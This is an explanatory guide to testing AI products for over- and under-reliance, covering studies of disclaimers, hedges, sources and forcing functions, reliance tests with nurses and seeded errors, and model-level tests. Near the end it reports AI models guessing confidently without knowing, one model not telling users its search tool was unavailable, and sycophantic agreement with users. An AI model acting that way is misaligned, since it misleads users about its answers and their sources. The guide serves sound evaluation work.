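The most common remedy is a disclaimer such as "AI-generated content might be incorrect", which Vorvoreanu calls the "warning sticker strategy". People seem to have learned its message, she says, but the usual wording doesn't cover missing information.

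Disclaimers did fairly well in an experiment with 400 people recruited online, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and answered again. The researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad. One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a sentence reminding them to verify it.

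On the logic questions, the disclaimer group accepted 44% of wrong advice, compared with 56% in the group given plain advice. They also rejected less of the right advice, 29% compared with 34%. These rates count only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Neither rate improved significantly on its own, but the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted did. That ratio did not improve significantly in the bean task. Two logic questions in one short session are weak evidence for a permanent notice, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it.

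### Signals of when to verify

Vorvoreanu's team found that people are generally not inclined to verify AI outputs, so the second goal is to draw attention to the outputs that need checking. A fixed disclaimer does not help users choose which ones to check. Microsoft suggests expressing uncertainty and using "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an answer. The evaluation combines usability tests with a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task as a user would. Both should show whether users understand that they need to review outputs and whether the design gets them to do so.

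The wording an AI product uses to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's", although a designer might treat the last two phrases as interchangeable.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how hedging affects reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Its 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, half of them wrong. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but…").

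Without hedges, people accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected about 12% of its right ones. First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 52%, and impersonal hedges reduced it to 60%. Rejection of right answers changed little, at about 10% with first-person hedges and 11% with impersonal ones. However, people who had no AI answered only 35% of the questions the AI got wrong incorrectly.

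The researchers in this experiment put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. The improvement probably came from extra checking. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A product that hedged mainly its doubtful answers might do better.

Within the impersonal group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but it also raised rejection of right ones from 5% to 17%. First-person hedges lowered people's average willingness to use the system to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A vendor therefore has a commercial reason to choose the wording that reduces over-reliance less.

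Bo and colleagues tried shading the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, acceptance of wrong advice dropped from 56% to 38% and rejection of right advice rose from 34% to 48%, but only the first change was statistically significant. A word can be improbable without the answer being doubtful, and the researchers had not told participants how the shading worked. Participants also rated the shaded advice as less accurate and less helpful.

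Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forced reflection in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

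These forcing designs lowered acceptance of the AI's wrong identifications from 64% to 48%. Across all the meals, however, participants picked the right ingredient about equally often, 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. The averages imply that participants did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. People also tended to do better on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted less. The benefit of forcing was larger for participants who enjoy effortful thinking, so a team should look at results for different kinds of user as well as the average.

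### Easier verification

Vorvoreanu's third finding was that many people struggle to verify AI outputs. Most products offer citations in a format borrowed from research papers, and she suspects that this format makes answers look too trustworthy to need checking. Microsoft evaluates whether sources and explanations are easy to find, accurate, and usable by people with accessibility needs. Usability tests then measure task accuracy, time and satisfaction to show whether these aids help.

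*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and source links on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers accepted (*o*) | Right answers rejected (*u*) |
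|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 78% | 33% |
| **Explanation** | 83% | 22% |
| **Sources** | 68% | 27% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept everything, whereas sources improved both rates. The values of *o* are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

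Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said "yes", more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but included population figures that put the share near half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with such an explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest that products highlight inconsistencies. However, the researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred for only three of the twelve questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

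A more recent paper, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people decide better when they can see the separate verdicts behind an AI's overall one. The 240 participants, who had all bought or assessed used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them and was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants saw only its overall verdict. The other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications.

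Seeing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong advice from 58% to 64%. The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In a real product, disagreement may well be a sign of error, so showing the verdicts could be more useful there, but only if users act on the disagreement.

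Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations, which raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60% to 62%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The best-performing group, which had both explanations and separate verdicts, decided correctly on 67% of cars, but would have scored 75% by always following the AI.

### How measures backfire

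Buçinca and colleagues argue that people treat the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence and seldom examine each one for the bad reasoning it is supposed to expose. This fits the results for Theta, whose explanations raised ratings of its justifications from below 3 to about 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Sources can work in the same way. Microsoft warns that their mere presence can make people trust an answer more, and several of Kim and colleagues' participants said the same. When the AI was wrong, sources without an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. But people shown these sources accepted fewer wrong answers, even if they never clicked on them. The experiment is evidence that good sources can help on balance. It provides little evidence about fabricated or irrelevant sources, which would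 make an answer seem just as credible without giving people a real way to check it.

Friction tends to fail in the other direction, by making people rely too little on the AI. In the bean task, Bo and colleagues gave one group the steps of the AI's calculation but left people to work out the final number. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, *o* dropped from 85% to 57%, but *u* rose from 9% to 33%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. Many presumably decided that working out the answer wasn't worth the effort.

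Whether this trade is worth making depends on how much harm each mistake does. Over 1,000 used cars, separate verdicts would lead people to accept about 37 more correct pieces of advice and 15 more wrong ones. That is a net gain only if accepting wrong advice does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. The same display could therefore be a sensible remedy for under-reliance in one product and harmful in another.

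Most of this evidence comes from online participants making single choices with no lasting consequences. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies have mainly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. A lawyer reviewing her fortieth contract of the month may not respond to a hedge or a link as these participants did.

### Choices made at launch

Users form expectations before they meet any of these features. In a synthesis of earlier research, Microsoft (2024) reported that people form a picture of a generative AI system early, that this picture has long-term effects, and that a wrong one can eventually lead them to abandon the product. UXmatters' *First Session Trust in AI Products* (2026) recommends using the first session to show what the system does, how it works and why it exists, and to show its limits before users over-rely on it.

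A lawyer's first session with the contract assistant could consist of twenty practice clauses, including several that the assistant labels wrongly, with the correct label shown after each decision. Lawyers would see what its mistakes look like instead of just reading that mistakes are possible. But training is unlikely to be enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about common errors did.

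Names and marketing claims also shape expectations. Vorvoreanu lists responsible marketing as one way to teach people how generative AI works. In a talk, Kim, the lead author of the experiments on hedges and sources, describes another study in which portraying language models as machines, tools or companions changed the mental capacities people attributed to them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* reports that framing also changed behaviour, as its title indicates.

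That 2026 paper describes an attempt to reduce reliance without interrupting participants' writing, by telling them what values an AI might have. The result suggests that a product's description can affect how people use it, though less reliance is not necessarily more appropriate reliance.

An advertisement that says the assistant "reviews contracts like a senior partner" would undermine the product's own warnings. The team can treat such claims as part of the design and show them to participants before a reliance test, so that the results include their effect. Some regulators already restrict what carmakers may call driver-assistance features.

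Default settings determine what happens when users make no choice. Microsoft considers the risk of over-reliance higher when an AI can act before anyone can review the action. In the meal experiment, one forcing design hid the suggestion until the person clicked to see it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and the more intrusive ones. The contract assistant could hide its labels on liability clauses until the lawyer asks for them, and show them immediately on administrative clauses, where the company wants lawyers to accept them unread.

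A company can also limit early access to trained users. Microsoft's list of risky user characteristics supports starting with people who know both the task and the tool, such as contract lawyers who have completed the practice clauses. Their results will probably look better than those of later users, so the company should repeat the test with each new group before extending access.

### Tracing a measure to a requirement

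Any of these measures can backfire, so each one needs a stated purpose and a condition for removing it. Suppose that in a first test, lawyers accept 24% of the assistant's wrong liability labels, above the 10% limit, and reject 4% of the right ones, within the 5% limit. The team watches them work and sees that many skip the check because finding the relevant rule in the company's policy takes too long. A designer proposes a link beside each label that opens the policy at that rule.

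Before building the link, the team records that it should help meet the 10% limit on *o* by making checks quicker. The team also decides to keep the link only if it lowers *o* by at least 10 percentage points while *u* stays at or below 5% and a typical clause still takes no more than ten minutes.

In the next test, lawyers accept 72 of 300 wrong labels without the link and 66 of 300 with it, so *o* falls from 24% to 22%. The sampling error on that difference is about seven points either way, or more if a few lawyers account for most of the decisions. A ten-point gain is unlikely, so the team drops the link. With only 50 wrong labels in each half of the test, the margin would have been about 16 points, and a ten-point gain would still have been plausible.

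The failed test also helps the team find the real cause. If lawyers rarely opened the link, slow checks were probably not the main problem, and the team might next try hiding the label until the lawyer has judged the clause. If they opened it and still accepted wrong labels, the policy may be unclear.

The final design needs testing as a whole, even if every part has passed its own test. Sources alone reduced acceptance of Theta's wrong answers to 68%, but sources with an explanation reduced it only to 77%.

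## Testing users for over-trust and under-trust before release

A reliance test measures over-trust (*o*) and under-trust (*u*) by having people like the product's future users try a nearly finished version with errors deliberately added to its outputs. In a hypothetical example, a company sells hospitals an assistant that labels referral letters "urgent" or "routine", and a triage nurse accepts or changes each label. The company has set limits of 10% on *o* and 5% on *u*, and it knows from earlier evaluation that 4% of the labels are wrong.

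### Setting up the test

The participants should be triage nurses from several hospitals, not the company's own staff or volunteers from an online panel. Their level of experience can greatly affect the results. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A test with only senior nurses would therefore probably understate over-trust. The company should recruit new and senior nurses in the proportions that hospitals employ them, and report each group's results separately.

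The nurses should work in the software they normally use, at their normal pace, with the usual phone calls. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, ran pilot sessions to set the time limits for an experiment in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. They chose limits tight enough that participants would need the chatbot. That suits a study of how people over-rely, but limits tighter than those in real work would probably inflate *o*, so a company testing against a requirement should base the pace on hospital records.

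Reading a document on a screen is the real task for referral letters, but not for many other products. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of AI help with diagnosis used written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. To test an assistant that speaks up while a doctor is talking to a patient, a company would need actors to play the patients.

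The test also needs to include the unusual cases that will arise in real use. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, give the example of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the Army tested it with a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated passes. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that the tests had lacked. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the missiles, but they had been trained to trust the system. In the triage test, the unusual cases might be letters about two patients at once, or letters whose most worrying symptom is in the last line.

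The team should test the version that the company intends to release, including its introduction screens and usual delays. The team can run the model once on all the letters and store the labels, so that a change to the model during the test doesn't spoil the comparison between nurses.

The best seeded errors are mistakes the model made during earlier evaluation, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Two senior clinicians should independently agree on the right label for each letter, and the team should set aside any letters they disagree on. The mix should include urgent letters that the assistant labels "routine", since a missing alarm can mislead people as much as a false one. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share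 of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, but the difference is large enough that a team should report missing alarms and false alarms separately.

Some nurses should triage the same letters without the assistant. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends comparing people who have an AI with people who use the current method. Without that comparison, the company can't tell whether a nurse who accepted a wrong label would have made the same mistake alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made diagnostic accuracy significantly lower than it had been without AI.

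The comparison also shows whether the product helps. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good advice or used the model badly, but the trial didn't measure which.

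A team can recruit fewer people if it tests each person both with and without the assistant, but each person needs different cases for the two conditions. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after getting AI help, on the same day, so some of any improvement may have come from taking a second look. The triage company can avoid this by dividing its letters into two sets. Half the nurses use the assistant for the first set and work alone on the second, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some nurses start with the assistant and others start alone.

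Before the first session, the team should write down its limits, its rules for excluding participants and how it will treat half-accepted outputs. It should also record what participants click and copy, to help explain any failure afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that participants who over-relied tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections of the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the misinformation.

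### What the user would have decided alone

To separate the assistant's influence from the nurse's own judgement, the test can ask for two decisions. The nurse reads the letter and records a label, then sees the assistant's label and gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues define two measures for studies of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the final answer was right.
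- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the user's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the final answer was still right.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Neither counts the cases in which the first answer matched the advice.

Suppose the company tries two versions of its interface, A and B. Nurses make 1,000 decisions with each, and 200 of the 1,000 labels are seeded errors.

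| Nurse's first answer | Assistant's label | Decisions | Final answer right, version A | Final answer right, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 84 | 105 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 105 | 126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For version A, RAIR is 84/120 and RSR is 105/150, so both are 70%. For version B, RAIR is 87.5% and RSR is 84%.

With version A, nurses reject 36 of the 800 right labels. That makes *u* 4.5%, which is within the limit, but only because the nurses already agreed with most of the right labels. When their first answer was wrong and the label was right, they rejected the label 30% of the time. They also accept 95 of the 200 wrong labels, so *o* is 47.5%. In 50 of those cases, the nurse had made the same mistake before seeing the label. In the other 45, the nurse switched from a right answer to the wrong label. A better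 interface might prevent many of the 45, but the 50 probably call for better training in triage or more time per letter.

The same counts show whether the nurses with the assistant are more accurate than the assistant alone. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this requires the nurses to correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting right labels. With version A they correct 105 and introduce 36, but the test contains five times as many wrong labels as real work does. At the real error rate of 4%, nurses who behaved the same way would make about 21 corrections and 43 new errors per 1,000 decisions, so hospitals would get more accurate triage by following the assistant every time. With version B, the nurses would make about 25 corrections and 18 new errors. A team that adds errors to a test has to adjust for them before drawing conclusions about overall accuracy.

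Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who give their own answer first may rely less on advice than they would if it appeared immediately. If nurses will normally see the label as soon as they open the letter, the release decision should rest on *o* and *u* from a test that also shows it immediately. A smaller group can answer before and after seeing the label, so that the team can calculate RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing first answers from the decisions of people who never had the AI, and the team can use the comparison group for this.

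A team should report both measures, since a design change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's advice, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the fall in RSR could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to nearly 25%.

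### The same counts, different over-reliance rates

Researchers don't agree on which of these figures to call over-reliance. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they found three views of appropriate reliance:

- The traditional view, which ten studies take, compares the final decision with the advice. Users should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought at first.
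- The appropriateness view, which another ten take, is that of Schemmer and colleagues. It looks only at cases in which the user's first answer and the advice differ in correctness.
- The dominance view, which two take, comes from Cabitza and colleagues. It asks whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

The views differ most clearly over the 50 cases in which the nurse and the assistant were both wrong from the start. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance. The appropriateness view leaves them out because nobody can tell whether the nurse relied on the assistant. The dominance view classes them as "detrimental reliance".

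For version A, over-reliance is therefore 95/200, or 47.5%, on the traditional view. It is 45/150, or 30%, if the team counts only the nurses who started with the right answer. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides by all the cases of initial disagreement, which gives 45/270, or 17%. A company could choose the figure that suits it without falsifying anything, so a requirement should state what the team will count and what it will divide by.

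The review also gives a company little reason to skip its own test and cite published results instead. Interventions meant to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Forced reflection and second opinions were among the methods that helped, while showing people the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference. Few of the studies tested experts, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance directly but only eight measured under-reliance. A company can use these results to choose which designs to try, but not to predict what triage nurses will do with a particular product.

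### Agreement rates and trust questionnaires

The two invoice offices had equal acceptance rates but very different values of *o*. Acceptance rates don't distinguish the two versions of the interface in the triage test either, because the nurses' final answers match the assistant's label in 859 of 1,000 decisions with each version. Nurses also switch to the assistant's answer equally often, in 129 of 270 disagreements with each version. But their final answers are correct 869 times with version A and 911 times with version B.

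Questionnaires can be a weak guide to how much people follow an AI system's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. The questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance (RAIR), the rate at which people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance (RSR), the rate at which people kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, stayed at about 70%. A trust questionnaire alone would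 have missed the main result, because average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

In the same experiment, participants who trusted the AI more made better use of its right advice (higher RAIR) but were worse at resisting its wrong advice (lower RSR), so there is no trust score that a product ought to reach. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on matching trust to a system's abilities and concluded that the way researchers measured the match often limited what they could learn about the methods they were testing.

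A questionnaire can still help explain a result. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published scales for trust in automated systems, which vary widely in reliability and validity, and recommend combining surveys with measures of behaviour. Some scales measure only how much a person trusts the system, while others separate trust in its competence from, for example, trust in its intentions. A short scale works well in the breaks between batches of letters and a longer one at the end of the session, but too many questions tire people and make their answers less reliable.

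With little extra effort, the team can also ask each nurse to estimate how many labels in 100 are wrong. Comparing the estimates with the true figure of four helps show whether nurses who accept wrong labels overestimate the assistant's accuracy or accept them for another reason, such as lack of time.

### How many seeded errors the test needs

Suppose nurses accept 10% of wrong labels. If each decision is independent, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is 0.9 to the power *n*. This is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. So if nurses catch 29 out of 29, the company can say with 95% confidence that *o*, the rate at which they accept wrong labels, is below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that *o* is below 5% would take 59 errors, all caught, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

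A test that allows no acceptances needs only 29 seeded errors, but it often fails good products. If the true acceptance rate is 5%, which is half the limit, the nurses will still accept at least one of the 29 errors 77% of the time. With 180 seeded errors, the company can allow up to 11 acceptances and keep the same 95% confidence, and a product with a true rate of 5% will pass about 81% of the time.

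These figures are correct only if each decision is independent, but decisions by the same person usually resemble each other. If one nurse in ten accepts every label unread and the other nine catch every error, the true value of *o* is 10%. Testing three nurses on ten errors each gives the company 30 trials, which appears to be more than enough. But there is a 73% chance that all three are careful, so a product that only just reaches the limit would pass most of the time. The company would need 29 nurses, and testing each nurse on more errors would not reduce that number.

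Real people fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a nurse's response to one error says nothing about the same nurse's response to the next, and 1 if every nurse accepts either all errors or none. When each person sees *m* errors, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

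With ten errors per nurse and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 29 trials become 82, although the formula is rough for such a small test and errs on the side of caution. The fairer test of 180 errors grows as follows, with acceptances allowed in the same proportion:

| Seeded errors per nurse | Total seeded errors shown | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 180 | 180 |
| **5** | 324 | 65 |
| **10** | 504 | 51 |
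| **30** | 1,224 | 41 |

If each nurse sees ten errors instead of one, the company needs 129 fewer nurses. Going from ten to thirty reduces the number by only ten more and triples the length of every session. The team can estimate ρ from a pilot, and it should also analyse the final results by person. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, did this by treating the repeated answers of 20 trainee doctors as 20 clusters. The same arithmetic applies to *u*. Because correct labels are plentiful, the number of nurses limits its precision, not the number of letters.

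A test can also use too few seeded errors. If all 51 nurses see the same ten wrong labels, the test covers only ten mistakes, which may happen to be easy to spot. It is much better to give each nurse a different set of ten from a pool of 100 errors. At an error rate of 4%, the company would have to check about 2,500 letters to collect 100 real mistakes, so it should start early.

### When wrong outputs are too common

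In the triage test, 20% of the labels are wrong, although the real error rate is 4%. Researchers often use even higher rates. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their last 40 suggestions wrong, and half of the advice in the hotel-review experiment was wrong. Raising the error rate saves time, but it can also make participants more alert than they would be at work.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. So the number of errors people see in a test can change how willing they are to rely on the product.

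Rare events are also harder to catch. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and they missed fewer as cancerous cells became more common. Taking the majority vote of seven people made misses slightly more frequent, because the individuals tended to err in the same direction. Checking an AI's labels is a different task, but it also involves looking for something rare. A triage test with too many errors will therefore probably make *o* look lower than it will be in a hospital.

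The remedy is to run at least part of the test at the real error rate. At 4%, a nurse has to read 250 letters to see ten errors. At two minutes a letter, that takes a little over eight hours, or five sessions of 100 minutes. If the company can't do this with every nurse, it can test most of them at 20% and a smaller group at 4%. If the nurses tested at 20% accept 8% of the wrong labels and those tested at 4% accept 16%, the 16% figure is the better guide, and the company shouldn't claim to have met its limit.

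The team also shouldn't tell nurses after each letter whether they were right. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. One in five of the images that needed labels was cancerous, and participants got feedback on a separate set of images. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of one in five, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. In a reliance test, feedback on many seeded errors could similarly train people to catch mistakes, and the released product won't give them that training.

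### Participants who expect a trick

Nurses will look for mistakes if they guess that the company is counting the ones they miss, so the invitation can truthfully describe the study as a trial of new triage software. The first letters can all be labeled correctly, as in the mammogram experiment, where ten correct suggestions established the system's credibility before any wrong ones appeared.

Payment can also distort behaviour. Liu and colleagues warned participants that they might earn less if they didn't take the tasks seriously, but few employers give such a warning about each document. A flat fee for attending avoids that pressure.

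Nurses may still behave differently in the test than at work, so the team needs to check. It can compare the time nurses spend on each letter in the test with hospital records. If they take three minutes in the test and two at work, they are checking more than usual, and *o* will probably be higher after release. The team can also ask the nurses at the end what they thought the study was about, and report the results with and without those who guessed its purpose.

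### Complacency that takes weeks to grow

A single session may end before users' attention drops. Razin and Alexander argue that a test needs enough time and interaction for trust to build, but few studies provide this. Wischnewski and colleagues' survey counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. Attention sometimes drops sooner, though. In the experiment on permission requests in Claude Code, people's detection of dangerous commands fell by more than two-thirds within one session.

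The company can hold its five sessions over several weeks, ideally with nurses using the assistant on practice letters in between. Each nurse would meet about two seeded errors per session, at unpredictable points. With 51 nurses, the last session would include 102 seeded errors, enough to reveal a large rise in *o*. The company should give the last sessions the most weight when deciding whether to release the assistant, because they are closest to ordinary use. Even a month of testing can't show what nurses will do after a year, so some teams also plant errors after release.

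### Deceiving the participants

A test with seeded errors withholds information from participants and can harm them or others. The most serious risk is to patients, and the company removes it by using old letters whose outcomes can no longer change.

Participants may also leave with false beliefs. A nurse who accepted a wrong label might conclude that a certain combination of symptoms is routine. Telling nurses only that some labels were wrong would not correct this, so at the end the team should show each nurse the specific errors and the right answers. Anthis and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent before their experiment, and debriefed participants afterwards.

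The consent form can tell nurses that the assistant makes mistakes without saying how many of them the team has planted. Nurses who know about the errors may look for them, but the test loses little realism because a responsible company would also tell its users after release that the assistant makes mistakes. Nurses who feel misled after the debriefing should be able to withdraw their results.

The last risk is to the nurses' jobs. A hospital manager would want to know which nurses accepted which errors, and nurses who suspect that their manager will find out have another reason to behave unusually. The company should promise in writing to give hospitals only group results, and should destroy the key that links names to answers after the analysis.

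## Testing whether the model itself encourages misplaced trust

The triage test needs about 50 nurses and several weeks, so few companies will repeat it for every new version of a model. Tests on the model alone are much cheaper, and a team can run them before any user sees the product. A model may guess in a confident tone, answer the same question differently the next day, agree with whatever the user already thinks, or encourage people to depend on it. Testers look for these behaviors by sending prompts and scoring the replies. The scores describe only the replies and don't measure *o* or *u*, because no user is there to accept or reject the model's answers.

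### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and lets a model answer each question or decline. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

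Leading models differ widely on this. Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

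Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 750 of 1,000 questions. The first guesses on 60% of the rest and gives 150 wrong answers, while the second guesses on 4% and gives 10. If users accept 67% of wrong answers from either, as people did with unhedged medical answers in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, they form about 100 false beliefs from the first assistant and 7 from the second, even though the over-reliance rate is 67% for both. The guesses mislead users because they look just like the answers the assistant knows.

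However, a low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers reliable, because the rate covers only the questions that the model can't answer correctly. A small model called LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%. If it answered 10% of the questions correctly (an invented figure), about 42% of the answers it gave would be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 often guesses when it can't answer correctly, but it answers so many questions correctly that only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. A team needs both the hallucination rate and the share of given answers that are wrong.

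It should also check the denominator of any published rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for an October 2025 update on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests.) The model answered 44% correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 52%. These figures total nearly 100%, so the rate seems to be a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis divides by only the questions the model did not answer correctly, which would give a rate of about 93% for the same results.

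Models can also mislead people about where an answer came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task would normally require a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final replies, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions that its products use to prevent such behaviour, so the rates in ChatGPT may be lower. People who think of generative AI as a kind of web search would have little reason to suspect that the model had not searched.

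### Different answers to the same question

Most benchmarks count how many questions a model gets right on one attempt, which can hide how often its answers change. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would score about 97% on such a benchmark but would get five attempts in a row right only 86% of the time. Users rarely see those repeated attempts. An employee might ask an assistant about parental leave, check the answer, find it correct and tell a colleague that the assistant knows the policy. The colleague words the question slightly differently and gets a wrong answer, but has reason to trust it because the first employee checked.

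A team can test its own product for this. The triage company could send each practice letter to its assistant ten times, with small changes in wording that don't affect the urgency, and count the letters that get more than one label. But a model can be consistently wrong, so the team has to report accuracy alongside consistency. A nurse who gets the same wrong label three times may well take the repetition as confirmation.

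### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or adopt their views. A simple test is to ask the model the same question with and without a hint about what the user believes. For the triage assistant, the team could send each letter once without a note, once with a note that the nurse thinks it is routine, and once with a note that she or he thinks it is urgent, then count how often a wrong hint changes a correct label to a wrong one.

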